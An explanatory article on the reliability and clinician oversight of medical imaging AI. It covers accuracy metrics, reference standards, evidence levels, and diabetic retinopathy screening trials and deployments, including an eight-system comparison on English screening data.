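# Reliability and clinician oversight of AI in medical imaging, from retinopathy screening to radiology triage

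## What imaging AI does and how its accuracy is measured

Imaging AI is software that analyses a medical image, such as a retinal photograph, an X-ray or a CT scan, and returns a judgement about disease. Most products cover a single condition, or a short list of them, in a single kind of image. By December 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had listed more than 1,300 authorised AI devices, of which 1,039 were for imaging, according to Applied Radiation Oncology's *Radiology AI Tools Dominate Latest FDA Device Approvals* (2026).

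Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes does to the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. It is a leading cause of vision loss worldwide. It begins with microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the vessel walls) and small haemorrhages. In the most advanced form, proliferative retinopathy, fragile new vessels grow. Clinicians commonly grade the disease in five steps: none, mild, moderate, severe and proliferative. Patients often notice no symptoms until the disease is advanced, so health services photograph the retinas of people with diabetes even if they feel well.

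A brain bleed, or intracranial haemorrhage, is bleeding inside the skull, for instance after a fall. A CT scanner uses X-rays to build cross-sectional images of the head, in which fresh blood usually appears brighter than the brain around it. The blood can press on the brain and injure it within hours or less, so delays in reading the scan matter.

A screening mammogram is a breast X-ray of a woman with no symptoms. European programmes read each one twice, although Vara, a Berlin company that sells mammography AI, says around 97% are normal.

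### From pixels to an action

In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (2017), Krause, Gulshan and colleagues at Google describe a retinal system that reduces each photograph to a grid of 779 by 779 pixels and represents each pixel as a set of numbers for its colour. A microaneurysm fills about seven pixels in this grid, but could fill one or less in the 299 by 299 grid used by an earlier version of the system.

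The grid then goes into a convolutional neural network, a long chain of simple calculations. Small filters slide across the image, each multiplying neighbouring pixels by a set of weights and adding up the results. Further layers do the same to the output of earlier layers, so early layers pick out edges and spots and later ones pick out larger patterns. The last layer produces numbers between 0 and 1, which in this system indicated the grade of retinopathy, signs of swelling at the centre of the retina (macular oedema) and whether the photograph was good enough to grade.

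A program sets the network's weights during training. It runs the network on a photograph whose grade is known, measures how far the output is from that grade, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Krause and colleagues repeated this over more than 1.6 million photographs from about 239,000 people, trained ten networks and combined their predictions. Researchers have since built broader models that take in several kinds of image at once, but Gurnani and Kaur (2026) note in *Artificial intelligence in ophthalmology* that most eye-imaging systems in use still rely on convolutional networks.

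The system flags an eye when its score passes a threshold that people choose. If an eye scores 0.62 for moderate or worse retinopathy, the system flags it at a threshold of 0.5 but clears it at 0.7. (The score means a 62% chance of disease only if someone has checked that 62% of eyes with that score turn out diseased.) The threshold also affects which errors the system makes. Krause and colleagues set theirs for high sensitivity, and when their system was wrong by two grades or more, it graded too high 53 times and too low 3 times.

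Depending on the product's task, a score above the threshold can send a patient to an eye specialist, move a head CT up the reading queue or put a mark on a mammogram. A score below it can close a case as normal. An ungradable image yields no usable score, so someone has to take another photograph or refer the patient without a result. In *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device*, Ong, Taribagil and colleagues (2025) could confirm an image-quality check for only 21 of 36 approved eye-imaging products.

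### What the clinician still does

Imaging products differ most in how much of the reading they leave to a person. A detection aid marks places that may be abnormal, but the radiologist still reads the whole image and decides whether each mark matters. Under US device regulations (eCFR), makers may not intend such a product to replace the radiologist's review, sort the queue or recommend a diagnosis. Companies have sold detection aids for mammography since the early 2000s, and according to Vara, a recurring problem has been too many marks on harmless tissue.

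A diagnosis aid adds a judgement about how suspicious a finding is, but the clinician still makes the diagnosis and decides what to do. Most current breast imaging AI works this way, and many products combine detection with diagnosis. Detection and diagnosis aids are both assistive systems, since the clinician sees their output while reading the image. This output influences the reading, because people tend to accept a machine's answer even against their own evidence (automation bias).

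Triage software changes the order in which radiologists read scans. Under the US definition, it notifies clinicians that a time-sensitive scan is waiting, but it is not allowed to mark a location in the image or remove any scan from the queue, so a radiologist still reads every scan. If the software misses a bleed, the radiologist reads that scan in its usual turn, or slightly later if flagged scans move ahead of it.

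An autonomous system issues a result without a clinician reading the image. In April 2018, the FDA authorised the first such system in any field of medicine, IDx-DR, to read retinal photographs in primary care. Vara received a European CE mark for an autonomous breast imaging system in September 2026, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* (2026). The certificate covers only organised screening. The software reports the mammograms it classifies as clearly normal, and at least one radiologist reads each of the others. Vara calls this "autonomous triage", which can be confusing because triage software in the US sense may never take a scan away from the radiologist, whereas Vara's product is designed to do so.

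Even an autonomous result is only a reading of the image. US rules in eCFR's *Subpart B—Diagnostic Devices* require makers of retinal software to warn users that it gives "a screening diagnosis only" and that patients need to be advised to get follow-up care.

### Sensitivity, specificity and predictive values

To measure accuracy, researchers run a system on people whose true condition they know and count four outcomes. People with the disease are true positives (TP) if the system flags them and false negatives (FN) if it clears them. People without the disease are false positives (FP) if the system flags them and true negatives (TN) if it clears them. Then:

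- Sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN)
- Specificity = TN / (TN + FP)
- Positive predictive value = TP / (TP + FP)
- Negative predictive value = TN / (TN + FN)

Sensitivity is measured only in people who have the disease, and specificity only in people who do not, so neither depends directly on how common the disease is. Predictive values combine the two groups, so they depend heavily on it. For example, a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, given to 1,000 people in each of two places, will have different predictive values if the disease is more common in one of them.

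| Per 1,000 people | 20% have the disease | 1% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| With the disease | 200 | 10 |
| True positives | 180 | 9 |
| False negatives | 20 | 1 |
| False positives | 80 | 99 |
| True negatives | 720 | 891 |
| Positive predictive value | 180/260 = 69% | 9/108 = 8% |
| Negative predictive value | 720/740 = 97% | 891/892 = 99.9% |

The test is equally good in both places. In the second, though, 990 healthy people produce 99 false alarms, and these swamp the 9 true ones. For any prevalence (the share of people who have the disease):

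Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Breast screening is close to the case in the right-hand column. In PRAIM, a German study of 463,094 women, radiologists reading without AI detected 5.7 cancers per 1,000 women. A developer who tests on a collection in which half the images show cancer can therefore report a much higher positive predictive value than the same system would achieve in a screening programme.

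The negative predictive value misleads in the opposite direction. At 1% prevalence, a program that cleared everybody would be right 99% of the time and would find no disease. A claim that 99% or more of an AI's "normal" reports are correct therefore means little unless its sensitivity is also reported.

Each threshold gives one pair of sensitivity and specificity. Lowering the threshold catches more disease but causes more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots all these pairs, with sensitivity on the vertical axis and 1 − specificity on the horizontal. The area under the curve (AUC) is 1 for a perfect system and 0.5 for random guessing. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen diseased image scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. Krause and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.986 for mild or worse retinopathy and, at their chosen threshold, a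 sensitivity of 97.0% and a specificity of 91.7%. For one category of triage software, the FDA associates effective triage with an AUC above 0.95.

The AUC is useful for comparing systems because it does not depend on a threshold, but this is also its weakness, since clinics have to use one. If a hospital's scanner raises every score by the same amount, the ranking of the images and the AUC stay the same, but a fixed threshold now flags many more healthy people.

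### Where the right answer comes from

Calculating any of these measures requires a reference standard for who has the disease, and for many images that standard is human opinion. Krause and colleagues describe three common ways to combine the opinions of several graders. Researchers can take a majority vote of three or more, have a senior grader settle disagreements between two others, or have the whole panel discuss every disputed image until all agree.

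The choice of grading method makes a large difference. Three retina specialists graded the same photographs alone, then discussed them until they reached a consensus. Judged against that consensus, the specialists working alone correctly cleared 99% of the images without moderate or worse disease but caught only 74.4% to 82.1% of the images with it. Their majority vote caught 88.1%, and the remaining 11.9% were identified only through discussion. If anything, these figures are too high, because each specialist helped decide the consensus.

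Three general ophthalmologists also graded the images, and a specialist reviewed the cases where their majority vote differed from the consensus. Missed microaneurysms accounted for 36% of these errors. Another 20% came from artefacts, such as dust on the lens that looks like a lesion.

A faulty reference standard can make a system's measured accuracy too low or too high. If software detects a microaneurysm that the graders missed, the detection counts as a false positive. Software that has learned the graders' habits may repeat their mistakes, which are then scored as correct. A faulty standard can also hide improvement. When the Google team gave its network higher-resolution images, the AUC for mild or worse retinopathy rose only about 1% when measured against the majority vote, but it rose from 0.952 to 0.984 against the consensus. A team that had only the majority vote would have concluded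 that resolution hardly mattered.

Agreement among a panel also doesn't guarantee that its diagnosis is correct. Diagnosing macular oedema properly generally takes stereoscopic photographs or a depth scan, so the panel instead relied on fatty deposits near the centre of the retina. In breast screening, a biopsy can settle whether a suspicious finding is cancer, but women with a normal result do not get biopsies. Researchers have to wait for interval cancers, which surface between screening rounds, and a study that stops too early counts missed cancers as correct all-clears. Readers can judge these methods only if researchers report them. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sets out the minimum that an AI accuracy study should disclose.

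### What each kind of study can show

An AI system can be accurate without benefiting patients. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, distinguish accuracy from benefit using a six-level scale adapted from one published in 1991. In ascending order, the levels are technical feasibility, stand-alone accuracy, effect on the radiologist's diagnosis, effect on treatment, effect on patients' health, and costs to society. Study designs differ in the highest level they assess.

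A retrospective test, in which researchers run the system on stored images with known answers, is the cheapest study design but provides the weakest evidence. Researchers can cover many cases quickly, including rare findings, but the images have been selected, and the test leaves out the time pressure, interruptions and varied equipment of live clinics. Its results can substantially overestimate reliability in use, according to *TRIAGE* (2026), a guide to assessing clinical AI.

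In a reader study, clinicians read the same stored cases with and without the AI. This can show whether the AI's output improves their reading, and US regulators require evidence that detection and diagnosis aids do so. However, the readers know that no patient depends on their answers, and the cases usually include far more disease than clinicians see on an ordinary day.

In silent mode, the system is tested on live scans while its output is hidden from clinicians. This can reveal problems with local cameras or patients before they harm anyone. Such problems are called distribution shift, meaning that the data in use differ from the data used to develop the system. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* (2026), a British team first ran its chest X-ray system in silent mode and used the findings to choose settings. Lana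 Tikhomirov and colleagues reviewed silent-mode trials and found that teams differed greatly in how they ran them and what they measured, and had no clear guidelines to follow, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026).

In a prospective accuracy study, researchers fix the plan in advance, recruit patients and test every patient with both the AI and the reference standard. A proper reference standard can reveal disease that both the radiologist and the software missed. A silent trial often can't detect these cases because it has only routine reports to check against. Neither design shows how clinicians would act on the AI's output.

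Before-and-after studies can measure how AI affects care, because clinicians act on its output. Researchers compare outcomes such as waiting times or cancers found before and after the software is introduced. Staff, scanners and patients also change over those months, so it is hard to tell how much of any difference the software caused. Comparing groups over the same period has a similar problem unless the groups are assigned at random. In the PRAIM study, radiologists chose when to use the AI, and 6.7 cancers were detected per 1,000 women in the AI group, against 5.7 in the other group. If radiologists used the AI more readily for suspicious images, the software did not cause all of that difference. Statistical adjustment can correct only for differences between the groups that the researchers measured.

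A randomised trial removes this doubt by randomly assigning which patients get care with AI. It provides the best evidence that the AI caused a change, but participants usually cannot avoid knowing whether the AI is on. The review *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence and Radiologists* (2025) lists this lack of blinding as a common limitation. A trial also tests one version of the software in one set of clinics, so its result may not apply to other versions or clinics.

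Most published evidence sits low on this ladder. Of the 131 studies that Ong and colleagues found on approved eye-imaging products, 11 let the AI affect care and one was a randomised trial. In radiology, Antonissen and colleagues examined 421 papers added since an earlier count in 2020. About 24% assessed more than feasibility and accuracy, and 16% were prospective. A third of the 173 products had no peer-reviewed paper. The search ended in March 2023, before the large breast-screening studies appeared.

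Vara cites the PRAIM study as the foundation for its autonomous certificate, but PRAIM tested radiologists reading with the AI's support, as The Next Web noted. The software never closed a case alone, and the study's size does not make up for that difference.

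## Retinopathy screening without a specialist, from camera to referral

Fewer than half of people with diabetes in the United States keep to the recommended schedule of eye examinations, according to *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018), which tested the first autonomous screening system. Autonomous screening moves the examination to a place these patients already visit, such as a family doctor's office or a diabetes clinic. A nurse or assistant photographs both retinas, and software checks the quality of the photographs and grades them. The patient goes home with a referral to an eye specialist or a date for the next screening. Patients with disease can be missed or drop out at any step.

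### The four steps and how each can fail

The operator seats the patient at a retinal camera in a darkened room and takes one or two photographs of each eye. IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, needs two, one centred on the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and one on the fovea, the point of sharpest vision. The cameras are non-mydriatic, meaning they can usually work without drops to widen the pupil.

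Retinal photographs fail most often in older patients, because a small pupil lets in too little light and a cataract blurs the view. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues, 2026) reports on the system's use without pupil-dilating drops in 875 inpatients at a German diabetes hospital. Examiners could not photograph the retinas of 10.5% of the patients, and the software rejected the photographs of another 26.1%. Only 32% of patients with pupils under 3 mm received a diagnosis. The mean age was 46 for patients who received a diagnosis, 61 for those whose photographs were rejected and 64 for those who could not be photographed.

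Image quality also depends on the operator's skill. In the German study, the software rejected 46.9% of one medical student's images on the first day and none on the fourth. After a break of 196 days, the student's rejection rate had risen to 18.8%. In one comparison reported by MDedge, 42.5% of photographs taken by medical assistants in primary care were ungradable, against 14.5% of those from specialty clinics, which had a trained photographer.

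At the second step, the software decides whether the photographs are good enough to grade. IDx-DR uses a separate algorithm to check focus, exposure, colour balance and whether the right part of the retina is in view. It responds within seconds, so the operator can retake the photographs while the patient is still in the chair. In the system's main trial, operators had three attempts, then widened the pupils with drops and had three more. The German hospital's protocol allowed neither drops nor a second attempt once the images had gone to the software, which helps explain why so many of its patients got no result.

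A strict quality check turns away people with healthy eyes, but a lax one may let the software clear an eye it cannot assess. The Italian product DAIRET has no quality check. *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care* (Vassallo, Delfino and colleagues, 2026) compared its output with an ophthalmologist's grading of 1,051 patients in Lodi. The software labelled every patient "suspected" or "not suspected", and most of the poor images were labelled "suspected". It flagged all 25 patients with moderate retinopathy, the worst grade in the study. But only 9.2% of the patients it flagged had disease that serious, so a clinic that referred them all would send about ten people to a specialist for each one who needed to go.

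The third step is the result, which in the American systems is a yes or no answer for "more than mild" retinopathy. That category covers moderate or worse retinopathy and macular oedema. Either answer can be wrong, and an English comparison of eight systems, described by Retinal Physician, found that error rates differ widely between products. A correct "no" can also mislead, because it covers only one disease. IDx-DR, for example, has no glaucoma detector. In its trial, it flagged 5 of the 11 patients who had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma. The other 6 would have gone home with a normal result.

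Finally, the clinic arranges follow-up based on the result. Under American guidelines, people with no retinopathy or only mild disease return in a year, and those with more than mild disease go to a specialist. Patients whose photographs remain ungradable also need to see a specialist. Whether patients get to that appointment depends on bookings, travel and cost. If a patient with a positive result never sees the specialist, the outcome is the same as if the software had missed the disease.

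### The IDx-DR trial

Between January and July 2017, Abràmoff and colleagues enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten American primary care practices. IDx, which made the system, paid for the trial. An outside contractor locked the software beforehand and kept the results from the company until the end. The operators were existing staff who had never photographed an eye, and they had four hours of training.

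For the reference standard, a certified photographer widened the patient's pupils after the AI examination and took stereoscopic photographs covering more than twice the area that the AI had analysed. The photographer also took an optical coherence tomography (OCT) scan, which uses light to build a cross-section of the retina. Three readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded the photographs without knowing the AI's result.

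The system had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7% for more than mild retinopathy, and it flagged all 16 patients with proliferative disease. It gave a result for 819 of the 852 patients with a complete reference grade, or 96.1%. Another 40 patients had no complete reference grade, so the accuracy figures cover 92% of the 892 people who finished the study. Nearly a quarter of patients needed eye drops to get photographs the system could use.

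An almost identical version had reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory collection of images. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the novice photographers and partly to the reference standard, which could reveal disease outside the AI's field of view. In the laboratory study, the experts graded the same photographs as the software.

Sensitivity exceeded the 85% target the researchers had set, but the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true values that fit the data) ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be below the target. The formal statistical test was easier to pass because it only had to rule out a sensitivity of 75%. The FDA based its 2018 authorisation partly on this trial.

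### AEYE-DS and studies in routine clinics

AEYE-DS is a later autonomous system that needs only one photograph per eye. Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, reported the three studies behind its two FDA clearances. Several of them work for AEYE Health, the system's maker. The studies' design closely followed that of the IDx-DR trial, with novice operators, up to three attempts before dilating drops and three after, and an independent reading centre.

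| Study | Camera | People screened | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Specificity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEYE-1 | Desktop | 531 | 93% (83–97%) | 91% (88–94%) |
| AEYE-2 | Handheld | 317, all from AEYE-1 | 92% (79–97%) | 94% (90–96%) |
| AEYE-3 | Handheld | 365 | 93% (80–97%) | 89% (85–92%) |

The paper's title refers to more than 1,200 patients, but that number counts the 317 people in AEYE-2 twice. The studies involved just under 900 different people, few of whom had the disease. The percentages for AEYE-1 are based on only 57 cases, 53 of which were detected, which is why the interval is so wide.

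Dvey-Aharon and colleagues present the 93% as an advance on the 87% of IDx-DR. They may be right, but the two intervals overlap widely and the trials tested different people. The practical gains seem more certain. The system gave a result for about 99% of patients in each study, and only 10% to 12% needed dilating drops. These drops carry some risk for people prone to angle-closure glaucoma, a sudden rise in pressure inside the eye, so a clinic with no eye specialist has good reason to avoid them.

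A handheld camera also suits clinics that lack the space or money for a desktop one. But when different novices photographed the same patients, the AI's results were slightly less consistent with the handheld camera (95% agreement) than with the desktop one (98%). Convenience also matters commercially. According to Dvey-Aharon and colleagues, the first two autonomous systems on the American market account for less than 0.1% of the country's retinopathy screening.

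Berrada, Crenier and colleagues (2026) tested an AI system during routine diabetes care at the endocrinology clinic of Erasmus Hospital in Brussels. They screened 405 patients and included 353 in the main analysis. The system had a sensitivity of 88.9% and a specificity of 98.7% when compared with one retinal specialist's grading. *AI system shows high accuracy for diabetic retinopathy screening* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the researchers declared no competing interests, but does not name a funder.

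The system flagged every patient with sight-threatening disease, but there were only three. Anderson reports that the photographs led to referrals for newly found eye abnormalities in 23.5% of patients, and that retinopathy accounted for only 15.7% of those referrals. A clinic that replaced its specialist grader with software that detects only retinopathy could miss many of the other abnormalities.

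*Effectiveness of artificial intelligence-based diabetic retinopathy screening* (Joseph, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of 863 people at five general practices and endocrinology clinics, funded by Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council. The AI had a sensitivity of 83.7% and a specificity of 96.1%. It judged 13.4% of images ungradable, slightly fewer than the human graders did, and the clinics referred patients whose images it could not grade to eye care.

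### How ungradable images change the reported sensitivity

Most of these studies calculate accuracy only for patients who received a result. The IDx-DR trial published enough detail to show how much this matters. Among the 819 patients with a result, 198 had more than mild retinopathy and the system flagged 173 of them. Another 33 patients had a reference grade but no AI result, and 10 of these had the disease. There are three ways to count them:

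| The 33 ungradable patients | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 173/198 = 87.4% | 556/621 = 89.5% |
| Counted as not flagged | 173/208 = 83.2% | 579/644 = 89.9% |
| Counted as flagged | 183/208 = 88.0% | 556/644 = 86.3% |

(The trial's headline figures differ slightly from the first row because they come from a statistical model, which also corrected the specificity for the deliberate recruitment of high-risk patients.)

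The first row describes the software, and the other two describe a screening service. If patients without a result go home without follow-up, the service finds 83.2% of the disease. If it refers all of them and they attend, it finds 88.0% but makes 23 more unnecessary referrals.

The difference is small here because repeated attempts and eye drops left few patients without a result. In Brussels, about 13% of patients screened had missing or ungradable images. If referable disease was as common among them as among the rest, and nobody followed them up, sensitivity across all 405 patients would be 88.9% × 353/405, or about 77%.

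Even that may be too generous, since people who are hard to photograph tend to have more disease. In the German hospital, examiners could not photograph 37% of the patients with severe retinopathy in the left eye, compared with 10.5% of patients overall. In the IDx-DR trial, 30% of the ungradable patients had more than mild retinopathy, compared with 24% of the others. Hunfeld and colleagues reported a sensitivity of 94.4% for severe retinopathy, but only among the 63.4% of patients the software could diagnose.

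### Google's system in Thai clinics

Thailand set a target of screening 60% of people with diabetes for retinopathy, but it had about 4.5 million patients and 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images away for grading, which could take up to ten weeks. Google's system could in principle return a result in under ten minutes. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics to see how the system fitted into ordinary work.

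Google's system rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Retinal Physician gives a range of 8% to 39% for rejected images in Thailand. The developers had trained the system on high-quality photographs and set it to reject poor ones, but nurses were screening dozens of patients an hour, often in bad lighting. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for those without a car or who could not take time off work. Some nurses were frustrated because they could see no disease in the rejected photographs, and they spent time retaking or editing them.

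The software ran on remote servers, so staff had to upload each photograph. At one clinic with a slow internet connection, patients had been waiting since six in the morning, and staff screened only ten of them in the first two hours.

*Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) explains that the researchers changed their procedure during the study. They had eye specialists first review ungradable images alongside the patients' records, instead of sending every patient with an ungradable image to an ophthalmologist. This spared some patients an unnecessary trip, but it brought specialists back into a pathway that was supposed to need fewer of them.

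Google and Rajavithi Hospital in Bangkok funded a larger prospective study, which ran from December 2018 to March 2020. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) analysed 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites. The system gave its recommendation during the visit, and regional retina specialists then read every image as a safeguard. A separate panel of retina specialists provided the reference standard.

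The system detected 91.4% of cases of sight-threatening disease, and the regional specialists detected 84.8%. Specificity was almost the same, at 95.4% for the system and 95.5% for the specialists. These results are strong evidence that the system could read photographs in working clinics, although the study excluded people whose eyes the staff could not photograph.

The study is weaker evidence for the service as a whole. In it, 2,412 patients (31.5%) were referred for retinopathy, macular oedema, ungradable images or poor eyesight. In their commentary on the study, *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, Yuan and Lee (2022) called the expected benefits, including better attendance after referral, "implied but unproven". They also pointed out that specialist care might not be available for everyone the system referred.

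### A second test for macular oedema

Some of those referrals are avoidable, especially for macular oedema. Graders cannot measure swelling in a flat photograph, so they look for fatty deposits, which can appear without swelling or be absent when it is present. In the IDx-DR trial, OCT scans revealed swelling at the centre of the retina in 19 patients, and the Wisconsin readers had recognised only 6 of them from photographs. The AI flagged 16 of the 19, but it gives a single result for retinopathy and oedema together, so it may have detected other damage in some of those eyes.

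A team including Shuyi Zhang of the Chinese University of Hong Kong tested a two-stage approach in which AI reads an OCT scan of patients whose photographs suggest oedema. Their paper appeared in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in June 2026, and HealthDay (2026) summarised the results. They first ran the system in silent mode on 603 people with diabetes, and it detected oedema with 98.8% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity.

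They then randomised 276 patients with suspected oedema. In the control group, every patient was referred based on the photographs, as in standard practice. In the AI group, the referral decision also used the AI's report on the OCT scan. About 30% of patients in each group had oedema. In the control group, 69.1% of referrals were for patients without oedema, compared with 24.1% in the AI group. None of the patients in the AI group who weren't referred had oedema.

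Suppose 300 of 1,000 patients with suspicious photographs have oedema. Standard practice is to refer all 1,000. At the 86.5% specificity measured in the trial, the second test would lead to referrals for the 300 and about 95 others, freeing about 600 specialist appointments.

The evidence on safety is weaker. The AI group contained only about 42 people with oedema, and a pathway that misses one case in 20 would have about a 12% chance of detecting all 42. The second test, an OCT scan, also cannot help patients whose photographs looked normal, because they never receive it. Several authors disclosed ties to industry, and two hold related patents.

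### Getting patients to the specialist

A referral protects sight only if the patient attends and can get treatment. In *Real-world integration of an autonomous artificial intelligence system for diabetic retinopathy screening* (2026), Gil, Arad and colleagues followed patients after the AI, AEYE-DS, gave its result. A novice operator photographed 256 people at an endocrinology outpatient clinic, and the system gave a result for 95.7% of them without pupil-dilating drops. The clinic's physicians counselled the 76 people it flagged, and the system automatically referred them to the same institution's retina clinic.

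Only 34 of the 76 (44.7%) completed the examination there. Four of those 34 needed injections into the eye or laser treatment. If the other 42 needed treatment at the same rate, about five more people should have had it. The researchers did not track whether any of the 42 saw a specialist elsewhere, so overall attendance may have been higher than 44.7%. That figure is still low for a clinic with counselling and automatic referral.

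AI screening in the clinic greatly increases the number of people who get examined compared with ordinary referral. Retinal Physician describes a randomised trial in young people with diabetes in which 100% of those offered AI screening on the spot completed an eye examination, against 22% of those referred to an eye-care provider. Patients could have the AI test during a visit they were already making, and the test itself counted as the examination. The 100% therefore measures completed screening, not attendance at a specialist after a positive result.

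A 2025 meta-analysis by Rahmati and colleagues, cited in Retinal Physician, found that AI screening improved attendance at follow-up appointments. This may be because a nurse who has the result during the visit can explain it and arrange the referral before the patient leaves. If the result arrives weeks later, staff have to contact the patient again. The Ophthalmologist's *AI Boosts Diabetic Eye Care Access* (2026) also reports that patients screened by AI in primary care were more likely to attend specialist eye care, but the analysis was exploratory and other differences between the patients could explain the result.

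Better attendance helps little if specialists have no appointments left. Long-standing criteria for screening programmes require diagnosis and treatment facilities to be in place before screening begins. England's programme, launched in 2003, combined photography and human graders with an organised national service. By 2009–2010, for the first time in at least five decades, diabetic retinopathy was no longer the leading cause of certified blindness among working-age adults there.

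## How the choice of system and threshold trades missed disease against workload

In England's screening programme, people read more than 12 million retinal images a year. A primary grader looks at every patient's images. More senior graders then read all those in which the primary grader saw disease or which they could not judge, plus a random 10% of those that looked normal. Most patients do not need a specialist, so software that safely cleared some of them would save many hours of reading. The product and its threshold determine how many hours are saved and how much disease is missed.

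### Eight systems on the same photographs

Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, in *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (2025), ran eight commercial systems on the same photographs from North East London. They had invited 25 companies whose products had a European CE mark or might soon have one, and had given them 15 months to submit software. Google and Digital Diagnostics, the maker of IDx-DR, were among those that did not take part. Some of the absent companies may have feared poor results, so the eight systems tested could be better than the market as a whole.

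The retrospective analysis covered 201,438 screening visits by 126,365 people in 2021 and 2022. About 39% of the visits were by south Asian patients, 32% by White patients and 17% by Black patients. Staff had used dilating drops and photographed two areas of each retina, as the English programme requires. No company had used these photographs to develop its system. The researchers ran the software on a secure server, and the companies never saw the human grades.

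The reference standard was the final human grade in the worse eye. English graders give an R code for retinopathy and an M code for maculopathy, which is diabetic damage at the centre of the retina:

- R0: no retinopathy
- R1: mild ("background") retinopathy
- R2: moderate to severe retinopathy
- R3: proliferative retinopathy
- M0 or M1: maculopathy absent or present

Patients graded R2, R3 or M1 have referable disease. Those graded R0M0 or R1M0 return for their next screening in one or two years.

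Rudnicka and colleagues envisioned using the software only to clear low-risk patients, with everyone else going to a human grader, including those whose images it could not assess. A false positive would therefore lead to a human reading, whereas in the American clinics that use IDx-DR it sends the patient to a specialist.

The systems differed widely. The counts in the last two columns below are approximate because they are calculated by applying the published percentages to the 24,479 visits with referable disease.

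| System | Sensitivity for referable disease | False positives among non-referable visits | Visits sent to human graders | Referable cases missed | Missed cases graded R2 or R3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 98.7% | 69.5% | 73.5% | 320 | 20 |
| EyeArt | 98.2% | 39.8% | 48.5% | 440 | 20 |
| EyeCheckup AI | 95.8% | 60.1% | 64.9% | 1,030 | 65 |
| OphtAI | 89.8% | 25.5% | 34.1% | 2,500 | 140 |
| DRISTi | 87.2% | 44.0% | 49.8% | 3,130 | 105 |
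| Remidio | 87.0% | 19.1% | 28.3% | 3,180 | 100 |
| MONA | 84.2% | 13.5% | 22.8% | 3,870 | 125 |
| Retmarker | 83.7% | 24.6% | 32.7% | 3,990 | 175 |

Thresholds explain only part of this spread. If two equally good systems differed only in threshold, one would miss less disease and the other would have fewer false positives. But EyeCheckup AI had more false positives than EyeArt and also missed more than twice as much disease. Retmarker did worse than MONA on both measures. DRISTi and Remidio had almost the same sensitivity, but DRISTi had more than twice the false positives. A programme that bought the weaker product of such a pair would have a higher workload, miss more disease, or both.

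### What MONA and NEC would each cost a programme

MONA and NEC are at opposite ends of the trade-off. MONA would send 45,860 visits to human graders and miss about 3,870 referable cases. NEC would send 147,957 and miss about 320. NEC would therefore require about 102,000 more readings over two years to find about 3,550 more cases, or about 29 readings for each extra case.

The grades show what kind of disease those cases are.

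| Final human grade | Visits | MONA flagged | NEC flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0M0 (no disease) | 131,669 | 4.3% | 61.4% |
| R1M0 (mild retinopathy) | 39,668 | 44.1% | 96.6% |
| R1M1 (mild retinopathy with maculopathy) | 18,620 | 79.9% | 98.3% |
| R2 (moderate to severe) | 3,881 | 98.4% | 99.8% |
| R3 (proliferative) | 1,978 | 96.8% | 99.5% |

About 3,740 of MONA's misses are mild retinopathy with maculopathy, and only about 125 are R2 or R3. NEC would find about 107 more of these more severe cases than MONA, but each would require roughly 950 extra readings. Much of that extra work would be on healthy eyes, since NEC flagged about 81,000 visits by people with no disease.

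Missing maculopathy is less serious than missing proliferative disease, but it can still cause harm. The M1 grade ranges from early changes that need no treatment to swelling that does. Rudnicka and colleagues checked what the programme had done for patients with referable disease and good eyesight whom the software would have cleared. Depending on the system, 5 to 24 of these patients had needed an urgent referral to an eye department for retinopathy, and another 6 to 56 had been referred less urgently. Most of the others had repeat photographs after one, three or six months, but would have waited a year or two if the programme had relied on the software.

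The workload also depends on whose work the software replaces. Under one proposal, it would replace the primary grader, and senior graders would read every flagged visit and a random 10% of the rest. Judging by the final grades, about 83,000 of the London visits needed a senior reading under the existing rules. Under the proposal, the number would be about 61,000 with MONA, 108,000 with EyeArt and 153,000 with NEC. NEC would remove all 201,438 primary readings but nearly double the senior graders' workload.

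An alternative is to keep the primary graders and use the software as a filter before them. *Automated grading in the Diabetic Eye Screening Programme* (2026), an evidence review for the UK National Screening Committee, considers both arrangements and suggests that low-specificity systems may suit the filter role better.

### Comparison with human graders

Primary graders detected 94.6% of referable disease in the London data, according to UK NSC. Only EyeArt, EyeCheckup AI and NEC did at least as well. Rudnicka and colleagues conclude that all eight systems matched or beat the primary graders on R2 and R3. The graders judged 95.4% of R2 and 95.8% of R3 cases to be referable.

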